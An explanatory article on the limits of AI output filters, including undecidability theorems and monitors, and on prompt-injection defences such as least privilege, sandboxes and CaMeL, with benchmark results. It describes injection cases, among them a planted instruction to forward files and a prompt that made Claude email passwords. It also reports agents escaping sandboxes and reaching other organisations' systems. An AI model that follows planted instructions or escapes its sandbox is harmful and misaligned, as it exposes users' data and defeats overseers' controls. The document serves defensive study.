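Suppose that every finite string is a possible output of the generator for some prompt and seed. The theorem is that an exact guard then exists if and only if an algorithm can decide the policy. "Decide" means that the algorithm takes any string as input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the string is forbidden.

Half of this is obvious. If such an algorithm exists, the furniture maker can use it as the guard.

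For the other half, suppose that someone already has an exact guard. The following procedure then decides the policy for any string w:

1. List all pairs of a prompt and a seed in a fixed order.
2. Run the generator on each pair in turn until one of them produces w.
3. Give the guard that prompt together with w.
4. If the guard blocks w, report that w is forbidden. If the guard passes w, report that it is permitted.

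The search in step 2 always ends, because every string is a possible output and the generator always finishes. The procedure needs this search because a guard may take the prompt into account, and an exact guard only has to be right about outputs that the generator can produce from that prompt. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but the theorem is only about whether a procedure exists.

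An exact guard would provide a way to decide the policy, so a policy that no algorithm can decide has no exact guard.

Fixing mistakes one at a time can't eliminate them either. If a guard for an undecidable policy were wrong about only finitely many strings, its developer could list them in a table of exceptions for the program to check first. The corrected guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible. Every guard for such a policy is therefore wrong about infinitely many strings. If the guard is sound, all of its mistakes are permitted strings that it blocks.

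Amer and colleagues prove that adding randomness to a guard doesn't remove the problem, because there is still some output on which the guard is wrong at least half the time. They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, as even a ban on a single word does, no algorithm can take the code of any guard and reliably report whether that guard is sound. An auditor can still prove that a particular guard is sound.

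### Banned phrases, false sums and harmful programs

A banned phrase is the easiest case. To keep the code name of an unannounced product out of its letters, the furniture maker needs a program that reads each letter once, taking one step per character. This guard is exact, and its policy can include some context. If the code name is "Heron", the program can block the word except where "Road" follows it. But the guarantee covers only the wording, so an exact guard has to pass a letter that describes the product without naming it.

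Policies about truth are harder to enforce. A guard can easily reject "7 × 8 = 54", but no algorithm can block every false statement about whole numbers and allow every true one if the statements may involve addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". Such an algorithm could be used to list all the true statements without including false ones, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies is impossible. If the statements involve addition but not multiplication, an algorithm for deciding them has existed since 1929. A filter that only checks the sums on an invoice also avoids the problem, because it can do the calculation.

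The case closest to security is a policy about what a program does when someone runs it. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant also writes small programs for the office, and the policy forbids any program that would delete the customer database. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An exact guard against deletion would be able to tell:

1. Take any program Q.
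2. Write a new program that first runs Q without touching anything else and then, if Q stops, deletes the database.
3. Ask the guard about the new program. It deletes the database exactly when Q stops, so the guard's verdict reveals whether Q stops.

For example, suppose Q checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, so nobody can tell by reading the new program whether it will delete the database.

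Rice's theorem extends this result to any policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, unless the policy forbids all programs or none. In practice, a cautious filter would block the program above without attempting the mathematics, because it contains a command to delete the database. This is sensible, but it also blocks programs that would never reach the command. The theorem implies that no guard can block every forbidden program while allowing every permitted one.

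The last example is a message that leads its reader to do harm. Amer and colleagues imagine a recipient who carries out any instructions perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. A message to such a recipient works like a program, so no exact guard exists here either. No person is like this, and the researchers warn that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. They add that an agent that reads documents doesn't automatically fit the description, even if it is vulnerable to prompt injection. The theorem therefore removes any general promise that a filter could catch every piece of bad advice about varnish, but it doesn't settle whether one could.

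### Judging a program or watching it run

A guard judges the text of a program before anyone runs it. A monitor, as Amer and colleagues use the term, checks each action while the program runs and can stop the program before the action takes place.

This makes the deletion policy easy to enforce. The monitor lets the program search through even numbers indefinitely and intervenes only to block an attempt to delete the database. Turing's result is no obstacle because the monitor works without predicting what the program will do.

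Such a monitor is exact, which means that it prevents every harmful action and interrupts no permitted run. Three conditions have to hold:

- Somebody has specified the harmful actions as a definite list.
- The monitor observes every action.
- The monitor can stop each one in time.

More generally, the policy for a monitor is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. The policy can therefore depend on earlier actions. For example, it might let the assistant email an outside address unless the assistant has opened the payroll file in the same run.

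The three conditions are hard for real software to meet. A program may affect the world in ways that its designers didn't count as actions, and computer security research has found many such side channels. Amer and colleagues cite this work as a reason to check the conditions in each system, not as proof that they always fail.

A monitor has the same limitation as the guard when the forbidden act is delivering a text. Suppose the assistant must not send anyone a program that would delete the recipient's files. Sending a message is usually permitted, so the monitor must determine what the attached program would do later, before the message leaves. Like the guard, it can't be exact. If the recipient's own computer has a monitor, however, that monitor can stop the deletion when it is about to happen.

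The mail assistant must satisfy both sorts of policy. "Send nothing to an address that isn't on the list" concerns an action, and a program can enforce it exactly. "Send no customer misleading advice about varnish" concerns a text, and monitoring the assistant's actions barely helps enforce it, because the assistant sends dangerous and helpful letters with the same command.

### Limited length and ordinary use

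Real models stop at some maximum length, so they can't produce every finite string, only a finite number of them. In principle, someone could write down the correct verdict for each possible output, and a program that looked up the verdict would be an exact guard. The theorem does not apply to a model with a length limit.

A table listing the correct verdict for every message within a length limit would be impractical to build. For messages of exactly 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possibilities, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Filling in the table would also require knowing the correct verdicts. The program that searches through even numbers fits on half a page, well within any model's limit, and a correct entry for it exists, but nobody knows what it is. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy,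 no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the matching guard. They add that this doesn't make the exact guard for any particular system unavailable or computationally demanding.

Limiting what programs may do can be more useful than limiting their length. If every program the assistant writes must finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, the furniture maker can test for harm by running the program in a closed environment with the input it will receive. The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but proofs about individual programs are still possible. Engineers have proved important properties of some, including the core of an operating system.

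The theorem also doesn't depend on how often each string occurs. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings and still almost never make a mistake in use, because nearly all of those strings may be ones that no model would ever write. For any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. Suppose a simple customer service bot gives one of 10,000 standard answers 99.9 per cent of the time. Staff could check those answers, and the guard could pass the ones they approve and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden answer, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. For a mail assistant, whose letters are nearly all different, a list of approved letters would be far too long to write.

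A filter can therefore be useful, and even rarely wrong, despite the theorem. Fred Cohen proved in 1987 that no algorithm can recognise every computer virus, yet virus scanners have remained useful. How often a filter errs has to be measured.

### What an attacker adds to the expected loss

Amer and colleagues also give a simple bound for the case where some users are attackers. Let α be the chance that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the chance that this attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage that such an output does. As long as no other use produces a gain that offsets the damage, then:

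expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose the furniture maker's assistant handles 200,000 messages a year, one in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5 per cent of the attackers' messages succeed, and each success costs at least €40,000. The expected loss is at least 0.0001 × 0.05 × 40,000 = €0.20 per message, or €40,000 a year. The expected loss is this high even if the filter makes no mistakes on ordinary mail and fails on only one message in 200,000.

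The bound is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the theorem, so it holds for banned phrases as well as for undecidable policies. A sound guard makes both σ and the bound zero, but a σ of zero for one attacker doesn't show that the guard is sound, because another attacker may still get through. The formula's inputs are uncertain, since a company rarely knows what share of its traffic is hostile, and σ can rise as attackers learn. But the formula shows three ways to reduce the loss. The company can improve its filtering, which lowers σ; restrict who may use the system, which lowers α; or limit how much damage one forbidden output can do, which lowers λ.

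Amer and colleagues conclude that if a rule forbids something by its meaning or effect, it should state an acceptable error rate, the kind of use it assumes and the attacker it must withstand, because a filter can't be expected to enforce it exactly. The furniture maker's rule that no customer's address may reach another customer should state these things if it covers descriptions such as "the white house opposite the church". If it covers only addresses written exactly as they appear in the customer database, an exact check is possible, but the rule protects less.

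They also object to treating excessive blocking as the safe kind of error. A filter that blocks every letter about varnish and cots will stop the bad advice, but also the warning that a varnish is unsafe. The theorem doesn't prove that the blocked texts include anything so valuable, but the researchers argue that anyone who claims a strict filter makes a system safe should have checked whether they do.

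### Permitted pieces and a forbidden whole

An exact guard judges each output correctly on its own. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this may not be enough, because several permitted outputs can combine into something the policy forbids.

This can happen without any attacker. Suppose the furniture maker's policy forbids revealing anyone's wages but permits averages. One letter gives the average monthly wage of the ten people in the workshop as €3,000. Another gives the average for the nine joiners, everyone except the foreman, as €2,900. Anyone with both letters can work out that the foreman earns €30,000 − €26,100 = €3,900 a month. Both letters comply with the policy, so an exact guard must pass them.

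The argument assumes that the user can obtain the pieces separately, that the filter checks each piece without the others, and that the user knows how to put them together. If all three hold, making the filter more accurate on single texts won't help, even when the policy is as simple as a list of banned words. The theorem of Amer and colleagues does not cover this problem because it applies to one output at a time.

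The severity of the problem depends mostly on the third assumption. A model that writes out the alphabet has supplied every piece of every forbidden text, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and say the risk has to be assessed case by case. The danger is greatest when the pieces take skill to produce but are easy to put together.

The second assumption holds less well for some current filters than it did in 2023. An exchange classifier reads the whole conversation, and a provider could also examine all of a customer's conversations together. Neither approach helps if some of the pieces come from another account or another company's model. Glukhov and colleagues expect that filters that examine more text would remain vulnerable, and they recommend borrowing other methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and controlling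 access. They also describe a system that accepts only approved inputs and returns only approved outputs. In principle its owner could check every combination, but there might be too many to check, and the model would be little more than a large lookup table.

Software can also combine the effects of ordinary actions. Moving a file into a shared folder and opening that folder to visitors are each ordinary, but together they publish the file. A monitor that keeps a record of the run can forbid this combination, but only if whoever wrote the policy anticipated it.

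Glukhov and colleagues have another result, for outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can write its answer in any code the user asks for, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. Any text could then encode a forbidden one, so a filter that judges outputs by their meaning must forbid everything or permit everything. This is compatible with the table of correct verdicts because Amer and colleagues forbid a fixed set of strings, whereas here the forbidden set depends on what the recipient can decode.

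The assumption about codes is strong, because existing models may not follow such instructions reliably and attackers don't usually know exactly which outputs a filter permits. The result also covers only filters that check outputs alone. A filter that also checks the user's request may detect the instruction to use a code, although Glukhov and colleagues think judging such instructions can be as hard as judging programs.

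In *Position*, the published version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) note that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length, and that their proof concerns programs. Yet a highlighted summary in the paper describes judging text by its meaning as undecidable in general, a claim the proof doesn't support for something like an ordinary business letter.

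### Filters with less computing power than the model

Even where an exact guard exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine filters that have limited computing time. Their main result is about input filters and has these assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter can't use the model's weights while it is working.
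- Innocent prompts are varied, so the filter can't simply memorise them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a long computation to solve, however many computers work on them at once.

Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. If the assumptions hold, some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones, roughly because recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can perform but no more than the model can.

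The phrase "there are models" limits the result considerably. The researchers construct a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They don't prove that the model the furniture maker rents behaves this way. In the version published the next year, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outside filter ought to work for every model, because whoever installs it may not be able to inspect the model. One bad case is then enough to refute a general guarantee. This is a good answer to a vendor who claims that a filter protects any model, but a weaker one for a company that wants to know how well one filter works with its one model.

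The assumption about computing power, by contrast, fits deployed systems well. Ball and colleagues point out that even Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and that a very large filter would add delay and cost. They conclude that an external filter can't be reliable if it uses far less computing power than the model. The theorem supports this as a claim about guarantees, but it doesn't predict how often a small filter will fail.

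A company could make the filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues doubt this would solve much. The company would have to make sure the filter was trustworthy, and if it could do that, it might as well use the filter's underlying model instead of the untrusted one.

The theorem doesn't cover every filter. Probes use the main model's own computation, which a separate input filter doesn't have enough compute to repeat. The proof therefore doesn't apply to probes, though they may still be unreliable. An output filter also has an advantage over an input filter if the model writes the forbidden answer in plain words.

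Ball and colleagues have a separate result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that the harm is hard to recognise, so that neither the model nor the filter can work out from the text how harmful it is. Their example is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of clients. Under this assumption, and again assuming time-lock puzzles, a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. They note that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. The result therefore matters little for a filter that looks for account numbers, and much more for one that is supposed to judge long-term plans.

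Popular accounts tend to leave out such conditions. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a mathematical argument that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". This is fair if it means that no filter is guaranteed to work for every model and every policy, but it would be wrong about a banned word, which a filter can block every time.

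Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by adapting Gödel's theorem to hostile prompts. NIST, where he works, summarises the result as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attacker, and recommends that developers keep monitoring and updating their guardrails. By the same proof, an updated set must also have holes, since it is fixed until the next update. Updating is still worthwhile because it closes the holes that attackers have already found, so they have to spend time looking for others.

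## Restricting actions instead of judging text

A filter can't always tell a planted request for invoices from an honest one, so a company can also use action limits, which restrict what the assistant can do in response to either.

### One stream for instructions and data

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains why prompt injection is so hard to stop by comparing it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, makes the comparison in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

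Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose the furniture maker's website has a box where customers type their name to look up an order, and a badly written program pastes whatever they type into a database command. An attacker can then type a name followed by another command. The database runs both, and may return every order it holds.

Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a gap and supplies the customer's name separately to fill it. The database never treats the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. Websites were slow to adopt such remedies, and attacks peaked around 2010, but SQL injection is now rare.

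A language model has no such gap, because the employee's request and the supplier's message reach it as one run of text. David C gives the example of a recruiter using a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements. If the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, the model may do so. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give less weight to instructions inside data, or try to detect injections. David C accepts that these techniques can make attacks harder, but he describes them all as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

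David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any of its tools, and to work out the worst that could happen. He wants them to focus on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't rely on a language model themselves. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests not using a language model for the job.

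The argument is convincing for a single model that reads everything in one prompt. Developers can still separate instructions from data outside the model, in ordinary code, and some of the limits below do that.

### What each limit enforces

Least privilege means giving the assistant's account only the rights its work requires. This limits the damage, whatever the cause, but somebody has to know in advance what the work requires, and the mail server has to offer rights that narrow. David C relays a stricter version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it processes. A timber supplier has no right to open the furniture maker's files, so the assistant would lose that right once it had read the supplier's message. An employee who wanted it to read the supplier's question and attach the correct drawing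 would have to attach the drawing herself.

A program can check each tool or recipient the assistant chooses against a list of allowed ones and refuse anything that doesn't match exactly. This is safe only if every tool and recipient on the list is harmless however the assistant uses it.

A closed network lets the program that runs the assistant connect to nothing outside, or only to approved sites, but an attacker may still be able to steal data through an approved site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from 2026, describes this problem in Claude Cowork, the company's assistant for office work. Cowork needs Anthropic's own service to run, so the network control allowed connections to it. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. Anthropic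 concludes that approving a site means approving everything anyone can do through it, and the company now also checks whose credentials each request carries.

A sandbox confines the code that the assistant runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the sandbox lets code read files but write only inside the project's folder, and it blocks network access by default. Relying on a sandbox means assuming that code can't escape it and that the user can tolerate losing whatever is inside. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, and keeps passwords outside it so that the code can't leak them. Claude could still damage the folder that the user has opened to it. The virtual machine also prevents the customer's own security software from inspecting what happens inside, and some companies have complained to Anthropic about this.

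Asking users to confirm each action ensures only that nothing happens without a click. It works as a safeguard only if they read each request and can judge it. Users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The sandbox helped by cutting requests by 84 per cent, because code that can't do much harm doesn't need permission.

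Anthropic has since added an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of "overeager" ones, which go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic treats the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

The last kind of limit is a rule on data flow, which restricts where text from a given source may go. The program might label everything in the supplier's message as untrusted and forbid untrusted text in the recipient field of an email. Such a rule works only if the labels are correct at the start and stay attached when the program copies, shortens or combines the text.

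### A message that asks for the files

Suppose an employee types, "Tell Anna in the workshop when the timber will arrive," and the assistant opens the supplier's latest message to find out. The message includes an instruction to forward the employee's files to an address nobody in the company knows.

The furniture maker could rely on a filter that detects such lines. Suppose the filter catches 97 per cent of them and the model follows the rest. If the filter's misses are independent, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded messages has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

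Or the company could allow mail only to recipients the user named. Before the assistant opens any outside message, the program takes "Anna in the workshop" from the employee's request and finds her address in the company's address book. If the model later proposes sending the files to a different address, the program compares the two addresses and refuses. The wording of the supplier's message doesn't affect this check, so 20 messages are no more likely than one to get the files sent. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor can block this sort of named action without error, provided that it checks every outgoing message.

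*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches against attackers who adapt. It builds on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out chores in a simulated workplace containing text planted to divert it. AgentDojo's planted texts are fixed, but in AutoDojo another language model revised them over six rounds, with feedback only on whether each version had worked. With an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks, but 28.0 per cent of the revised ones succeeded. With Progent, which restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, 7.7 per cent of the revised attacks succeeded.

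GPT-4o mini is an old model and easily misled. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6 per cent of the time. Limits that relied on a language model's judgement were also less effective against revised attacks. DRIFT restricts tool calls but also uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate of attacks against it rose from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent after revision.

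How precisely the user states the task matters a great deal. Some AgentDojo requests leave the choice of action to outside text, as in "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list". Without any defence, the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of these cases, against 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the two groups of more specific requests. Progent, DRIFT and a third system called ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11 per cent in every group, partly because Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read for many vague requests. The furniture maker's rule has the same difficulty with "Deal with the supplier's message". The request names no recipient, so the program can only refuse to send anything or ask whom the employee means.

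Even with a precise request, the rule stops only one kind of damage. The supplier's message might give a false delivery date, which the assistant would pass on to Anna. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the supplier's bank details to the accounts department, a forged message could supply the attacker's account number. The email would still go to the right colleague, and the company might pay the attacker.

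The rule is weaker still if the employee asks the assistant to answer the supplier. The supplier is then a permitted recipient, so a dishonest supplier, or a thief using the supplier's mailbox, can ask for the files and get them. A second rule, allowing the assistant to attach only files the user named, would prevent this. Neither rule prevents damage done without email, such as deleting a folder.

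Both rules also depend on the user's judgment, and attackers can deceive users. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by sending a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send stored passwords to an outside address. When the colleague ran it, Claude sent the passwords in 24 of 25 repetitions, because the instruction came from its own user. A rule allowing only recipients the user named would have permitted every transfer. Anthropic says only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have helped.

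### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, combines data-flow rules with Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models. One model plans but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the system in detail. Applied to the employee's request about the timber, it would work as follows:

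1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan line by line. It fetches the supplier's message and stores it under a name, without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter labels the stored message with its source and with the people who may read it.
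4. The interpreter gives the message to the second model, known as the quarantined model, and asks for the delivery date. The answer inherits the message's labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that considers the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

The plan might look like this, in simplified form:

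```
message = latest_mail(sender = "timber supplier")
date    = ask_quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", message)
send_mail(to = "Anna", body = date)
```

If the message contains an instruction to forward the files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The plan still has three lines, none of which touches the files. The attacker can only change the value of "date", but false content can still reach Anna that way.

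Separating the plan from the data is not enough when the attacker's text supplies a value that can cause harm, such as a recipient's address. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a discussion channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from it, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. Someone who writes in the channel can replace the address, and the same plan will send the note to the wrong person. The policy has to block this, for instance by denying any message whose recipient came from an untrusted source, but that rule would also deny the message if the address really were Bob's.

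### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 harmless tasks in four settings (office work, banking, Slack and travel) and 35 goals for attackers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests support the claim about attacks much better than the claim about task performance.

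*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival defence and compares it with an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The adapted version may perform worse than CaMeL can, and rivals have little reason to tune a competitor's system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran five models on the same 97 tasks without CaMeL, and the models completed 71 per cent on average, or about 69 tasks. The two tests had different set-ups, so the gap of 40 tasks is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

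Two other studies compared defended and undefended agents. Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the completion of harmless tasks the most on four of five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which several agents carried out together. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, or about 24 tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points, or about 15 tasks.

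They ran CaMeL without policies, so this loss comes only from separating the plan from the data. Enforcing policies increases the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), switching on CaMeL's policy checks reduced the tasks completed to 18 of 48 with each of the two models tested. The paper's own system, which also enforces data-flow rules, completed roughly twice as many, so stricter rules don't explain the whole loss.

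Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the planning model must fix its plan before the data are read. An ordinary agent that finds two conflicting delivery dates can search for an older message, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan already covers that case. In some maintenance tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby period, and the plan continued with the wrong figures.

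No plan is possible for some requests, such as "Do what the supplier asks." *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the method to agents that operate a computer's screen, notes that using two separate models can't help when the required steps are in the untrusted data. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found tasks in standard benchmarks that require decisions based on untrusted content nobody can verify. No system can complete these tasks with a safety guarantee, so a secure agent should fail them. Such failures account for part of CaMeL's loss.

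### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues were mainly interested in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents. They rebuilt AgentDojo so that, for example, separate agents handle email, calendar and files, which gave 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
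|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attacks that got through CaMeL all exploited the way one agent passes requests to another. The coordinating agent's plan pastes text from a website or a database into its request to a second agent. The second agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its planning model trusts any instructions an attacker put in the text. In a demonstration, an agent that should only have posted a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack also emailed it to an outsider, even though each agent kept to its own plan.

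Multi-CaMeL closes the gap with a rule much like the parameterised query. Each request to another agent separates instructions from data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the maintenance tasks, this lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average.

The last row of the table shows that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so AgentDojo's fixed attacks can no longer measure any benefit from adding CaMeL to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. The case for accepting CaMeL's drawbacks with such a model therefore depends on attacks that are not in the benchmark.

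The guarantee also depends on the interpreter's labels being correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that CaMeL can miss an indirect influence, which Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a plan picks one of two recipients according to whether the supplier's message contains the word "urgent". Both addresses come from the employee, but the supplier's message determines which one the program uses. The interpreter may still label the choice as trusted.

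### Other follow-up work in 2026

Several groups have tried to recover some of the tasks lost to such restrictions. *ATrust* (2026) widens the range of information that an agent may rely on as a task proceeds. This approach let between 0.18 and 4.48 per cent of attacks succeed across ten combinations of benchmark and model. In eight of the ten, the agent completed more of its users' tasks under attack than an undefended agent that was also under attack. This is easier than matching an undefended agent in ordinary use, because attacks disrupt the undefended agent's work too.

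*CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, includes a rule that prevents text the agent has read from filling the sensitive fields of a tool call. When the researchers removed the rule, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more of the harmless tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The rule seems worthwhile for a mail assistant with access to company accounts, but it may not be for one that only sorts newsletters.

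CaMeLoT, proposed by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time, so a plan can run many steps before failing at the last one. CaMeLoT can enforce a rule such as "nobody disconnects a computer from the network without approval from the incident team". If a plan breaks the rule, the checker produces an example of the violation, which the planning model uses to write a better plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

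*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that work through a command line, where a single tool can read, change or send almost anything. A simplified control based on CaMeL's principle checked commands before they ran, but made almost no difference to how many attacks succeeded. Progent, adapted in the same way, cut the tasks completed by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with usable figures. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations. Still, the results suggest that restricting tools works best when each tool does one narrow thing, because it is easier to limit which addresses an agent can email than which commands it can run.

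### Limits that someone sets wrongly

A limit gives no protection if it is set wrongly or if the system acts before the limit applies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws of the second kind in Claude Code. The program asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it processed the folder's settings before asking, so an attacker's code could run before the user answered. Anthropic also found that the standard, widely used components in its products held up, while the parts it had written itself failed. The furniture maker's recipient check would also be custom-written.

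Models can also find gaps by themselves. Anthropic has observed Claude models escaping a sandbox to complete a user's task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI did so in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anthropic did so in a statement that Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's tests had been misconfigured.

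Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Someone likewise has to add each new supplier to a recipient list and remove old ones. Employees who find the list too strict will ask for exceptions, and each exception lets an attacker do more.

Logs can reveal some of these problems. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may expose them. But an attack that a loose limit allows produces no failed calls. If an old supplier's address is still on the list and a thief now controls that mailbox, the furniture maker's log will show an ordinary message to an approved recipient.

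## Systems with and without guardrails compared

The CaMeL tests ran the same agents with and without one defence, so the difference in results was due to that defence. Studies of filters are harder to compare, because "without guardrails" can mean a model that answers almost anything or one that already refuses most dangerous requests.

### Four configurations

A model can be deployed with or without trained refusals, and with or without filters around it, which makes four configurations. Suppose each receives the same 100 forbidden requests. Trained refusals alone stop 90 of them, filters alone stop 90, and the model's mistakes are independent of the filters' mistakes. The table shows how many requests get an answer in each configuration.

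| | No filters | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| No trained refusals | Neither: 100 | Filters only: 10 |
| Trained refusals | Refusals only: 10 | Both: 1 |

The filter prevents 90 harmful answers in the first row and 9 in the second. A vendor who tests a filter on a model that hasn't been trained to refuse can truthfully report that it stopped 90 per cent of harmful answers, but a customer whose model already refuses most harmful requests will see much less benefit. If the filter and the model miss the same ten requests, the customer gets no benefit.

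The furniture maker rents a commercial model, so its system belongs in the second row. It may already belong in the last cell, since Anthropic runs its own filters on several models. A useful test for such a company compares the provider's filters alone with the provider's filters plus the company's own.

*SoK*, a 2025 paper with the same short title as the privacy survey cited earlier, evaluates guardrails against jailbreaks and covers both rows of the table. It measures how often attacks succeed with and without each guardrail, on a model trained to refuse and on a "weakly aligned" one, which has had less such training. The weakly aligned model only approximates the first row, because it still refuses some requests.

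The researchers judged each guardrail by security, efficiency and utility. Efficiency covers the delay a guardrail adds and the graphics processor memory it uses, and utility covers the legitimate requests it blocks. They measured all three so that a filter that blocks everything can't rank first. They also examined more specific questions, such as whether filters that follow a whole session cope better with attacks spread over several messages, and how the stage at which a guardrail intervenes affects the delay.

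### The Jev study

Jev is a "decision model" that returns a judgement instead of text. A program sends it a passage and a question, such as whether the passage is harmful, and receives a probability. According to PromptQL's *What Is Jev AI?*, the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released it in September 2026.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests Jev as a guardrail for a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. That name refers to the base version, which lacks the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant and usually teaches it to refuse, so the study is closest to a comparison of "neither" with "filters only". Even so, the model on its own failed to answer 193 of 720 harmful prompts, including those where its reply was empty.

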